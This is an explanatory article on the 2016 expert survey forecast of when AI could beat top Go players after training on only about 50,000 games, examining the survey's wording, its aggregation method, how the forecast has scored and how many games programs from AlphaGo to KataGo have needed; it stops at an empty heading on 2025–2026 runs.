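# The 2016 expert forecast of when AI would beat top Go players with only a human's number of training games

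## What the survey asked and what counts as a training game

In May and June 2016, several hundred machine-learning researchers answered a survey about the future of AI. One question was when an AI system could defeat the best human Go players after training on no more games than those players have played in their lives. According to a note with the question, one champion had played about 50,000 games over a lifetime. A program had beaten that champion two months earlier, but only after playing about 100 million games against itself. The published median forecast for winning with a human's number of training games was 17.6 years, or early 2034.

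### Go and AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround empty points, which count as territory, and to capture the other's stones. Hassabis (2016), the head of the AI company DeepMind, wrote in the announcement *AlphaGo* that the game was more than 2,500 years old and had more than 40 million players. The rules are simple, but a typical position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and no computer can work through all the continuations. DeepMind's program AlphaGo still beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016 (Fast Company Middle East, 2026).

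*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, by Silver, Huang and colleagues, describes the version of AlphaGo that existed a few months before that match. That version relied on two kinds of neural network, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters. The policy network takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. The value network takes a position and estimates who will win.

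AlphaGo combined the two networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by repeatedly extending the most promising lines of play and averaging the results. At each step down a line, the search picks the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of all lines searched through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already visited it. The search therefore starts with the moves the policy network rates as most probable and shifts to others if those turn out badly. At the end of each line, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a very fast simulated game from that position to the finish. After the search, it played the move it had visited most.

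Training adjusts the networks' parameters. AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from the records of 160,000 games on an online Go server. It then learned through self-play, playing 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. Training on each result made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. Finally, the improved policy network played more than 30 million games to produce training data for the value network. The developers trained the value network on one position from each of these games, together with the game's result.

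The survey question is about sample efficiency, which is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience. It limits the number of training games but not the computation, so a program can go over the same games many times. During the imitation stage, AlphaGo's policy network processed 340 million batches of 16 positions, drawn from 28.4 million distinct positions. On average it processed each one about 190 times, counting rotated and mirrored copies.

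### The 50,000 and the 100 million

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Each respondent was asked about a few randomly chosen tasks, and 42 were asked about Go. In the Go task, an AI system has to beat the top human players while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". For comparison, respondents were told that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself and Lee about 50,000 games in his life.

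Both numbers come from *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), in which Lake, Ullman and other cognitive scientists argue that neural networks learn differently from humans. The paper lists 160,000 human games and 30 million games of self-play in one round of AlphaGo's training. DeepMind repeated the process several times against successively stronger versions of the program before the match with Lee. This brought the total to at least 100 million games, or at least 2,000 times Lee's 50,000. Lake and colleagues found it impressive that Lee could compete at all, and asked what it would take to build a program that reaches professional level from only 50,000 games.

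The survey changed Lake and colleagues' challenge in two ways. It raised the standard from "professional-level" play to defeating the best players. It also required only the amount of training to match a human's, whereas Lake and colleagues had wanted a program with the "amount and kind of training human champions receive".

AlphaGo's use of data also looks larger when counted in games than in positions. Its value network learned from 30 million positions, about as many as the 160,000 human games contain, but each came from a different game. Positions from the same game share a result, so a network can memorise the game instead of learning to judge the board. When Silver and colleagues trained a value network on complete human games, its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. With one position from each of 30 million games, the figures were 0.226 and 0.234.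 So 160,000 games, more than three times the survey's limit, were too few for that network to learn to evaluate positions. This was one design from 2015, trained in a plain way, so the result doesn't establish a minimum for later programs. It does show that a 50,000-game limit hurts most by leaving a program only 50,000 results to learn from, even though it would still have millions of moves to study.

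Lake and colleagues cite David Silver of DeepMind for the 100 million figure but give no source for the 50,000. The 50,000 is plausible, since Lee had just turned 33 when he played AlphaGo, and five games a day from the age of five comes to 51,100. Few of those can have been tournament games. Takemiya Masaki, a leading Japanese professional, took 40 years and ten months to win 1,000 games, and only seven players in Japan had done so before him, according to *Yamashita takes commanding lead in 30th Kisei title match*, a bulletin from the Nihon Ki-in, the Japanese Go association. An anonymous commenter in Sensei's Library's *Forum for Nihon Ki-in new promotion system* wrote that a Japanese professional plays about 50 official games a year. At that rate, a player would play 1,400 official games in 28 years, under 3% of the 50,000.

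The rest would have to be practice. In 361points' *To Improve at Go, Play a Lot of Games*, a former trainee in Japan recalls a teacher's advice to play lots of fast games with the other trainees, at ten seconds a move. A 200-move game at that pace takes at most about 33 minutes, so five fit into less than three hours. Playing that much is easy to believe of a full-time student and harder to believe, though not absurd, of an adult with a tournament career.

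Professionals also study games they never played, and estimates of how many are even rougher. In *[Link] AlphaGo*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong from early 2016, one participant thought that a professional with ten years' experience might have played or watched more than 10,000 games and know perhaps 100,000 from records. Another thought 100,000 was too high and suggested tens of thousands, since professionals go through games slowly and spend much of their time on set problems and openings. One participant asked a professional, who guessed that a 30-year-old colleague had seen at least 50,000 games, and possibly many more. These guesses suggest that 50,000 is within a factor of a few of the number of games played, and that including studied games could multiply it several times. An error of that size matters only for a program whose number of training games is fairly close to the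 limit.

### Feasible, whether or not anyone tries

The forecasts concern when the task would become feasible, not when an actual match would take place. *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account by AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, gives the definition that respondents read. A task counts as feasible if at least one lab with top-level resources could complete it in under a year if it chose to. Respondents were to ignore whether any lab would choose to.

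Labs have had little reason to try to beat top Go players with so few training games. Self-play games require only computing time, and a lab that wants the strongest possible program has no motive to limit them. DeepMind, the obvious candidate, retired AlphaGo in 2017 after it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none, according to a University of Alberta timeline. If nobody makes the attempt, the absence of a winning program is very weak evidence that the task is infeasible. A serious attempt that failed would be better evidence. If a project succeeded within a year, that would show the task was already feasible when the project began, so the milestone can become feasible well before anyone demonstrates it.

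### What counts toward the limit

AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* calls the survey's tasks "relatively well specified", but the Go task has no rule for which training games to count. The item in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives only the two reference figures. It also leaves "defeat" undefined, whereas the item on the video game StarCraft 2 requires wins at least half the time.

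The most literal reading of "training only on" counts any game whose moves or result help adjust the program's parameters, whoever played it, so game records count. This slightly disadvantages the program, because Lee's 50,000 games are ones he played and don't include the records he studied. A like-for-like comparison could exclude records for both.

Whether records of human games count as training games can change the total greatly. Silver and colleagues tested a variant of AlphaGo that had no value network and had learned only from such records. It used more than 160,000 training games if those records count, and none if only its own games do. The variant was too weak for the milestone either way, with a rating of 2416 against 2908 for the European champion Fan Hui. On that scale, a 230-point lead means winning 79% of the time.

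Whether to count imagined games is harder to decide. AlphaGo's rollouts, the games it simulated while searching for a move, ran at about 1,000 a second on each processor thread, so a single thread would get through 50,000 in 50 seconds. If rollouts count, a program that searches this way reaches a human's lifetime total before it has finished the opening of one game. The rollouts of a match can reasonably be left out, because they fed a search tree that the program discarded afterwards and didn't change its networks. But AlphaGo's successors train their networks on the results of their own searches, so the imagined lines do affect the parameters. One argument for excluding even these is that the human estimate of 50,000 games leaves out the sequences that professionals constantly read out but never play.

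The Go item doesn't say whether a system may first train on something other than Go. Other items in the survey are more explicit. One asks for novice-level play at a randomly selected computer game after ten minutes' practice, and adds, "The system may train on other games." An item on recognising a new object from one picture allows labelled images of other objects, while the item on Atari games rules out game-specific knowledge. Since Grace and colleagues wrote permission into some items, its absence from the Go item could mean that other training is not allowed. But the text limits only the number of games, and training on books would not add to that number unless the books contained Go records. A language model trained on the web will have been trained on many Go records, and under the definition above they would count.

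Selection raises a similar but smaller problem. Lee came out of a system that starts many children young and keeps only the most gifted. A lab could likewise train a hundred programs on 50,000 games each and enter the best one, which would have used only 50,000 of the lab's five million games.

Suppose a program beats the world's best Go player after studying 40,000 professional games and playing 10,000 against itself. Its network had already learned chess, and it examined 500 possible continuations before each self-play move. If only real games count, it used exactly 50,000 and passes. If the continuations count too, it fails, because at 200 moves a game they add a billion. If earlier training is forbidden, it fails because it had learned chess, however few Go games it used. If it had studied a million professional games instead of 40,000, it would pass only if studied game records didn't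 count.

### The objection from prior experience

A reviewer of a paper by Lake and colleagues complained that comparisons of this kind are unfair, because people come to a new video game after years of solving overlapping problems, while the network starts from nothing. A beginner at Go, likewise, can already count, recognise shapes, follow a teacher's explanation and guess what an opponent is planning. Some deep-learning researchers also count evolution as an immense earlier round of training. On this view, AlphaGo's 100 million games had to cover both what Lee learned from his 50,000 games and the abilities he brought to them.

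Lake and colleagues agreed with the premise. They replied that people never start from scratch, and "that is the secret to their success". They argued that a machine also needs rich prior knowledge to learn as people do, and that the research problem is to find out what form that knowledge takes and how to build it. They cared less about whether it comes from evolution or from childhood. They doubted that training ordinary networks on many related tasks, or on vastly more data, would supply it, but thought the idea was worth trying.

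The reply works as a defence of their research programme, since the gap between 50,000 and 100 million games does point to something that people have and AlphaGo lacked. But it is in effect a concession that the game count is not a fair measure of how well each of them learns. It is also relevant to the survey question, which does not mention earlier training. If prior knowledge is what lets a person manage on 50,000 games, then a program barred from all other training has to do something no human has ever done. Letting the program learn first from other games and from text would be closer to the challenge Lake and colleagues had in mind. Letting it train on Go beforehand would not, because Lee had no experience of Go when he began.

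## What the surveyed researchers forecast

Grace and colleagues emailed 1,634 authors from the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, and 352 (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. To keep the survey to about 12 minutes, they showed each respondent only four of its 32 tasks, so the Go question had no more than 42 answers.

The aggregate forecast from those 42 people gives AI a 50% chance of beating top Go players with a human's number of training games within 17.6 years. Respondents expected 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years. Only three tasks got a later date than this one: writing a best-selling novel, matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition, and proving theorems publishable in top journals.

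### Two ways of asking

The 17.6-year figure combines answers to two questions. About half the respondents were asked in how many years a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities question). The others were asked how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years question). AI Impacts published the median answers to each. The dates below are counted from June 2016.

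| Question | Chance | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities | 10% | 3.5 | late 2019 |
| Fixed-probabilities | 50% | 8.5 | late 2024 |
| Fixed-probabilities | 90% | 19.5 | late 2035 |
| Fixed-years | 10% | 10 | mid-2026 |
| Fixed-years | 25% | 20 | mid-2036 |
| Fixed-years | 60% | 50 | mid-2066 |
| Aggregate forecast | 50% | 17.6 | early 2034 |

The two sets of answers differ widely. Anyone who expects a 50% chance within 8.5 years should put the chance within ten years above 50%, but the median answer to the ten-year question was 10%. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned different people to each question, so the gap must come from the wording or from chance. With only about 21 people per question, chance could account for some of it.

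The question wording probably accounts for most of the gap, because a similar one appeared when Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every task. The fixed-probabilities group gave timelines about 29% shorter for that question, after adjusting for respondents' region, seniority and other characteristics. The gap for Go is much wider. It also stands out among the survey's 32 narrow tasks. For 28 of them, the median fixed-probabilities answer put an even chance of success within ten years. Of those 28, the fixed-years group gave Go the lowest ten-year probability. The next lowest was 20%, for working out the physical laws of a virtual world.

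Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which way of asking is more accurate, so they averaged the two. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay in *Asterisk* magazine, Scott Alexander suggests that wording matters so much because most people, having no settled answer to most questions, make one up on the spot and are swayed by small cues. That seems likely here, since a researcher in 2016 could know a lot about neural networks without ever having considered how few games a Go program might need.

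### How 42 answers became one date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. They used gamma curves, a standard family for waiting times, in which the probability that the event has happened by year t is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ.

The shape k controls how the probability is spread out, the scale θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The paper's "median" is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

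As a simplified example, suppose there were only two respondents, each giving the median answers to one of the two questions. A gamma curve with k = 2.5 and θ = 3.9 fits the fixed-probabilities answers well, giving probabilities of 12%, 50% and 92% at 3.5, 8.5 and 19.5 years. A curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 34 fits the fixed-years answers, giving 10%, 24% and 60% at 10, 20 and 50 years. The second curve reaches 50% at 40.2 years, in 2056.

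The average of the two curves reaches 50% after 15.1 years, in mid-2031. This is well before the midpoint of 8.5 and 40.2 years because the method averages the probabilities at each date, not the dates. At 15 years the early curve is at 83% and the late one at 17%, so neither imaginary respondent puts the chance near even, though the average is 50%. The average curve is also very spread out, reaching 25% after about 7.5 years and 75% only after about 40, so the middle half of the probability runs from late 2023 to 2056.

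The published figure is 2.5 years later than the one in this example because Grace and colleagues averaged the curves of all 42 people rather than two curves drawn through median answers. A median doesn't depend on how far away the extreme answers are. If someone changed an answer from 30 years to 300, the group's median would stay at 8.5, but that person's curve would then add almost nothing to the average in the 2030s. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement calls.

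The 17.6-year estimate is not precise to a tenth of a year. In the two-curve example, the average rises by only about two percentage points a year around that date. If two of the 42 respondents had switched from being nearly certain that the task would be feasible by then to being nearly certain that it would not, the average would have dropped by almost five points and the date would have moved back by more than two years. The difference between the answers to the two questions matters far more, because "early 2034" is a compromise between a group that expected the milestone in the mid-2020s and a group that expected it around the middle of the century.

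### How the forecast has scored

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, which Levermore wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in February 2023, compared the forecasts for all 32 tasks with what had happened. He used only the fixed-probabilities medians. The survey called a task "feasible" if a lab could do it within a year, so he compared the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey with what had been publicly achieved by 6.5 years after it. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been achieved, while the respondents had expected about 9. The Go task was among the 22 that had not been achieved.

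Levermore summarised the results with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The survey scored 0.21, which Levermore revised from 0.19 after changing his mind about two tasks. The score would have been 0.26 if every forecast had been 1.5 times later, and 0.29 if 1.5 times sooner.

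That is a respectable result for the survey as a whole, but it is almost no evidence about the Go forecast, because early 2023 was too soon to test it. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last probability whose date had passed. For Go that was 10%, since the 3.5-year date had passed and the 8.5-year date had not. An unmet task with a forecast of 10% adds only 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, which is close to a perfect score. Reading the probability off the fitted curve instead gives 27% and an error of 0.07, which is still small.

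Levermore also warned that his count of 10 is probably too low, because he could include only what labs had done and disclosed, and more may have been feasible. This caveat applies more to the Go task than to most of the others, because labs have had little reason to attempt it.

Alexander's review from the same year also lists the Go milestone as unmet. He gives 2024.5 as the date by which it had a 50% chance of being met, which is 2016 plus the fixed-probabilities median of 8.5 years. He was impressed by the 2016 survey as a whole because, of the forecasts resolved by then, six were too early and six were too late.

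The first real test of the two ways of asking came in mid-2026, ten years after the survey. The curve fitted to the fixed-probabilities answers gives about a 60% chance that the task would be feasible by then, while the fixed-years respondents gave 10%. If the task was still infeasible, the squared errors are 0.36 for the fixed-probabilities curve and 0.01 for the fixed-years answers, so the fixed-years answers were far more accurate. If it was feasible, the errors are 0.16 and 0.81, and the fixed-probabilities answers were more accurate. The lack of an announced win doesn't settle the question, because feasibility depends on what a well-resourced lab could have done.

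### The repeats in 2022 and 2023

New groups of researchers have since answered the same question. For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the organisers contacted about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences and got 738 responses. Alexander gives the new even-chance date for Go as 2032. That was 7.5 years later than the date from the first survey, taken six years before, so the expected wait had grown. Across all 32 tasks, the median slip was three years.

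Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a distance that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. If six years sounds right for a problem that is hard but not impossible, they will answer 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. He has good evidence that the 2022 answers weren't closely tied to events. The poker program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019, and all three of the review's judges counted that as meeting the survey's poker milestone, yet the 2022 respondents expected the milestone in 2027. A more charitable explanation for the Go forecasts is that researchers revised their views after watching six more years of Go programs. The dates alone don't show which explanation is right.

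The third survey, in October 2023, was much larger, with 2,778 responses and around 250 estimates for each task, about six times as many as Go received in 2016 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The paper plots the aggregate date for Go on a chart without printing the number. It also lists the six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years, and Go is not one of them, so its 50% date was no later than about October 2033.

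They also tested whether the fixed-probabilities answers had changed since 2022. For Go, the average answer for a 50% chance, with extremes trimmed, was 1.55 years earlier than in 2022. The interval around that estimate runs from 4.68 years earlier to 1.59 years later (p = 0.34), so there may have been no real change.

The fixed-probabilities date moved from 2024 to 2032 between the first two surveys, but the aggregate date was early 2034 in 2016 and no later than 2033 in 2023. The most likely explanation is that the fixed-years answers were considerably earlier than in 2016, which would have offset the later fixed-probabilities answers. If so, the two ways of asking about Go now produce closer dates than they did. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a different broader pattern in the 2025 journal version of the paper, where 15 of the 18 tasks they compare with the 2016 results had moved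 later and three earlier.

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, and its results were still "coming soon" at the end of October 2025.

### The mathematics forecasts

Two of the three tasks that the 2016 respondents placed after Go were in mathematics. The aggregate forecast was 33.8 years (early 2050) for AI to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, and 43.4 years (late 2059) for it to routinely and autonomously prove theorems publishable in top journals, including coming up with the theorems. Respondents who were asked for probabilities at fixed numbers of years gave each task a median 5% chance within ten years.

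Both forecasts were far too late. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and the AI company OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by solving five of its six problems. By late 2026, AI systems had solved well-known open problems in mathematics.

Systems that can do this are well beyond the level of the Putnam competition, whose problems have known solutions. They also meet the main part of the theorem task. It is harder to check whether they meet the requirement to generate the theorems, because famous open problems have already been stated by other people. Even the later surveys did not predict how soon this would happen. According to Alexander, the even-chance dates had moved up by 2022 to 2027 for the Putnam and 2037 for theorems. In 2023, the aggregate forecast for solving a long-standing problem such as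 a Millennium Prize problem was still 27 years.

Unless some lab has met the Go milestone without announcing it, events happened in the reverse of the order the respondents expected. This is evidence against their ability to judge which problems are hard. Levermore's earlier test suggested they had some ability, because the Brier score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31 when he randomly shuffled the 2016 forecasts among the tasks. But his test covered only the first few years, when the mathematics forecasts were barely relevant. In the 2022 survey, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks respondents expected soonest and those AI achieved first.

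In 2016, Go understandably looked closer than research mathematics. A program had just beaten Lee Sedol and only had to do it with fewer training games, whereas no program was close to doing research mathematics. The respondents seem to have underrated how far AI could get with more computation, more data and a great deal of effort from the labs. The mathematics tasks allow all three, but the Go task caps the number of training games, and the labs have put their effort elsewhere. The mathematics results are therefore a good reason to distrust the 2034 date for Go, but they don't show that the milestone will come earlier. A system can prove hard theorems after training on an enormous amount of text and still need far more than 50,000 games to master Go.

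## How many games Go programs have needed since AlphaGo

Several Go programs have reached top human strength on the full 19×19 board with far fewer games than the roughly 100 million used to train the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. The lowest well-documented figure is between 1 million and 2.5 million games, or 20 to 50 times the survey's limit. Most of the reduction had happened by October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. Since then developers have greatly reduced the computation needed for training but have hardly reduced the number of games.

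### How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program that started from random play and knew only the rules. AlphaGo Zero has one neural network in place of AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. Given a position s, the network outputs a probability p for each move and a number v between −1 and 1, which estimates the result for the player whose turn it is. Training repeats four steps:

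1. In each position, the program runs 1,600 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search. Unlike AlphaGo's search, this one has no rollouts. Each simulation stops at the first position that the search has not yet examined, and the search averages the network's v for that position into the score of every move on the way there.
2. The search converts its visit counts into move probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves the program draws its move at random from π, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the most-visited move.
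3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1. The program stores s, π and z for every position in the game.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The improved network then guides the search in later games.

Within a simulation, the search picks moves by AlphaGo's rule, taking the move a with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a). Written out in full, the bonus is

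U(s,a) = k · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q, P and N mean the same as in AlphaGo's search. The sum runs over all moves b in that position, and k sets how much the search explores. The bonus for a rarely visited move grows with the total number of visits.

The network learns by minimising the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when p equals π. The third penalises large parameters θ, which discourages memorisation. The method works because the search looks ahead, which usually makes π a better guide to the position than p and gives the network a slightly stronger player to imitate.

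AlphaGo Zero also tested each new version of its network in 400 games, and used that version to generate training games only if it won more than 55% of the tests. At one round of testing per 1,000 training steps, the three-day run would have included about 280,000 test games, over five times the survey's limit. They don't count as training games here, because they were used to choose which network played next and not to adjust any parameters.

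Silver, Hubert and colleagues dropped the test in AlphaZero, which they applied to chess and shogi as well as Go, and always played with the latest network. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), who built *ELF OpenGo*, Facebook's open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero, trained a small network for 12 hours with each procedure. The one trained with AlphaZero's procedure won 100–0. They had expected this result because that procedure wastes less time waiting and so produces more games.

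### Hundreds of positions, one result

A 200-move game gives the network 200 positions to learn from, each with its own set of move probabilities (π), but they all share one result. Fifty thousand such games would supply about 10 million sets of move probabilities but only 50,000 bits of information about who won.

The results are also noisy. If a player leads for 150 moves and then loses through one blunder, the network trains on all 150 good positions as losses. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, calls this part of the training "highly data-limited". The move probabilities (π) are easier to get, because a program can improve them by searching an old position again with a better network, without playing another game.

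The shortage of results need not be as damaging as it was for the original AlphaGo, whose value network memorised its human games. Silver and colleagues later trained AlphaGo Zero's type of network on games from the same server, and its error was almost as low on new games (0.185) as on the training games (0.177). They combined move prediction and result prediction in one network and gave the results only a hundredth of their usual weight. Much of the earlier memorisation therefore came from the design of the network and its training. AlphaGo Zero still overtook the human-trained player within 24 hours, after roughly 1.6 million games of self-play.

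### MuZero's learned model of the game

AlphaZero uses the rules of Go to work out which position follows each move in its search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced those rules with three learned functions:

- The representation function h converts the recent board positions into a hidden state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ), which is an array of numbers.
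- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible move and gives the next hidden state, along with any immediate reward: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f gives move probabilities and a value for a hidden state: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

MuZero applies h once to the real board. From there, the search uses g to try moves and f to evaluate them, and it uses the rules only to check which moves are legal in the current position. During training, the program takes a position from a stored game and feeds the next five real moves through g. It then adjusts all three functions together so that the predictions match the search's probabilities and the game's result, without requiring the hidden state to represent stones on a board.

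In Go, MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero when both used 800 simulations a move. It trained on a million batches of 2,048 positions, but Schrittwieser and colleagues don't report how many games these came from. Its memory held the most recent million games, so the total was more than 20 times the survey's limit, and possibly far more. In an appendix about a variant for Atari video games, they give 0.1 training samples per position as the normal setting. If that also applied to Go, the run would have needed about 20 billion positions, or 100 million games, but this is a very rough estimate.

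A learned model is most useful where nobody has a good simulator, as in robotics. In Go, the rules are a perfect simulator and take almost no time to run. ELF OpenGo's game engine processes a move in about 1.2 microseconds, while each AlphaGo Zero simulation took about 250 microseconds, presumably nearly all of it for the neural network. Removing the rules would save less than 1% of that time, and MuZero has to run another network in their place.

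MuZero's approach does not obviously reduce the number of games needed in Go. AlphaZero is given the rules, so it can already examine any number of continuations without playing them, whereas MuZero has to learn from its games how the board changes. The MuZero variant designed to save data searches stored positions again with a newer network, but in Go it could do this with the real rules instead of a learned model.

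### How KataGo made training cheaper

KataGo is an open-source program that Wu developed at the trading firm Jane Street. Like AlphaGo Zero, it starts from random play and uses no human games. In a 19-day training run in 2019, it surpassed ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation.

One technique varies how much KataGo searches on each turn. On a random quarter of turns, it runs a full search of 600 positions (later 1,000) and records the outcome for training. On the other turns, it runs a quick search of 100 (later 200) only to choose a move. The quick searches finish games sooner, which provides more game results, while the full searches still provide good move probabilities.

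KataGo also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board. Ownership provides up to 361 separate training targets per game, so misjudging a corner produces an error in that corner, whereas a win or loss alone doesn't indicate where the game went wrong.

KataGo also adds "global pooling" layers, which compute averages and maximums over the whole board and make them immediately available at every point. Standard image-processing layers combine information from neighbouring points, so information about one corner has to pass through many layers before it affects the opposite corner.

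Wu tested these and other techniques by removing one at a time and training each version for about two days. The table gives the rating each version reached with the same amount of self-play computation, and how much longer training takes to reach that rating without the technique.

| Technique removed | Rating | Increase in training time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1329 | 1.00× |
| Varying the search effort | 1242 | 1.37× |
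| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then dropping failures from the training targets | 1276 | 1.25× |
| Global pooling | 1153 | 1.60× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1255 | 1.30× |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1139 | 1.65× |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1168 | 1.55× |

The product of the factors is about 9.1. Wu suspects the true figure is higher, since several techniques were still becoming more useful when the tests stopped.

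These factors measure computation. For techniques such as ownership prediction and global pooling, they are probably also a fair estimate of the savings in games, because removing those techniques doesn't much change how many games KataGo plays per unit of computation. But varying the search effort saves computation by playing more games of slightly lower quality, which is a poor choice for a program limited to 50,000 games.

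### The game counts

The table shows how many games each training run used in total and roughly how many it had used when the program reached top human level. Where the source gives only the time at which a program reached that level, the count is calculated as if the program played games at a steady rate.

| Run | Total training games | Multiple of 50,000 | Games by top human level | Multiple of 50,000 |
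|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million | 98 | about 2.5 million | 49 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million | 580 | not reported | – |
| AlphaZero, earlier run | about 21 million (estimate) | 420 | not reported | – |
| AlphaZero, 13 days | about 140 million (estimate) | 2,800 | about 13.5 million | 270 |
| MuZero | over 1 million | over 20 | not reported | – |
| ELF OpenGo | 20 million | 400 | about 11 million | 225 |
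| Leela Zero | no clean count | – | – | – |
| KataGo, 2019 run | 4.2 million | 84 | 1.0 to 2.5 million | 20 to 50 |

The AlphaZero totals are calculated from other figures. Tian and colleagues give 30 games per training batch, which comes to 21 million games over 700,000 batches. That ratio seems to belong to an early run that took eight hours to match the AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go* describes a run of 13 days, and in the version DeepMind (2018) published, AlphaZero took 30 hours just to pass the AlphaGo that beat Lee. In 13 days, 5,000 chips each playing about five moves a second would play about 28 billion moves, or 140 million games of 200 moves.

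*Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) explains that volunteers donated the computing time for Leela Zero, an open-source replication of the AlphaZero approach. Leela Zero's training games are hard to count cleanly because the program also trained on games by ELF OpenGo's stronger networks. Wu adds that some of Leela Zero's training data is no longer publicly available.

### How the programs' level was established

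The evidence for AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from matches against other programs. The three-day version won 100 games to none against the AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. The 40-day version won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, used similar reasoning to estimate that AI reached the level of top human players in 2017. AlphaGo's three wins over Ke Jie don't prove that it was the better player, but a later version beat that AlphaGo in 89 of 100 games. The later version would therefore be stronger than Ke Jie as long as the earlier one could beat him more than 11% of the time.

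AlphaGo Zero's figure of 2.5 million games is less certain than the final results. It is the number of games the program had played after 36 hours, when it overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee. The evidence that this earlier version was above top human level comes mainly from that five-game match.

ELF OpenGo provides the most direct evidence. An early prototype played four professionals from the world's top 30 and won all 20 games, taking about 50 seconds a move while the humans had unlimited time. Tian and colleagues changed the prototype's code during training and published no game count for it. Their main run matched its strength after about a million batches, or 13 million games, and they say the run became superhuman after nine of its 16 days. The run may have passed the best humans well before it matched the prototype, since a program that wins 20–0 is some way above its opponents.

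Wu estimated KataGo's level at different stages of training from matches against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo networks. He rated it a top amateur after 400,000 games, a strong professional after 1 million and superhuman after 2.5 million. Over half of these games were on smaller boards, from 9×9 to 18×18. Only about 375,000 of the first million were full-size, which is 7.5 times the survey's limit. However, the small-board games trained the same network, so they count under a literal reading of the survey question.

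KataGo used about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's computation but a fifth of its games. That was only 14% fewer games than the three-day AlphaGo Zero run used. KataGo's next major run also improved more in computation than in data. According to KataGo's own history, the run that ended in June 2020 learned 1.5 to 2 times as efficiently as the 2019 run. Yet it used only 8% fewer recorded positions, reaching a rating of 959 from 222 million, while the 2019 run reached 908 from 242 million.

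### After 50,000 games

Wu's published ratings begin at 400,000 games, so they don't show how strong KataGo was after 50,000. At a steady pace, it would have played 50,000 games in a little over two hours, with about 3 million positions recorded. At that point it was presumably well short of top amateur level.

AlphaGo Zero was weaker at a comparable stage. It generated games in rounds of 25,000, so it had completed two rounds by 50,000 games. After three hours, or about 200,000 games, it was still greedily trying to capture stones, "much like a human beginner", as Silver and colleagues wrote.

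Ladders are an example of how slowly these programs learn from games. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones, often across the whole board, and human beginners understand it after a few examples. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late. ELF OpenGo still made mistakes with them after 20 million games, and Tian and colleagues suspect that it memorised particular cases because its type of network is badly suited to the pattern. KataGo avoids much of the problem because ordinary code detects ladders and passes the result to the network. People can also have a teacher explain ladders to them, while ELF OpenGo had no stronger player to advise it (Facebook AI, 2019).

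### The runs of 2025 and 2026

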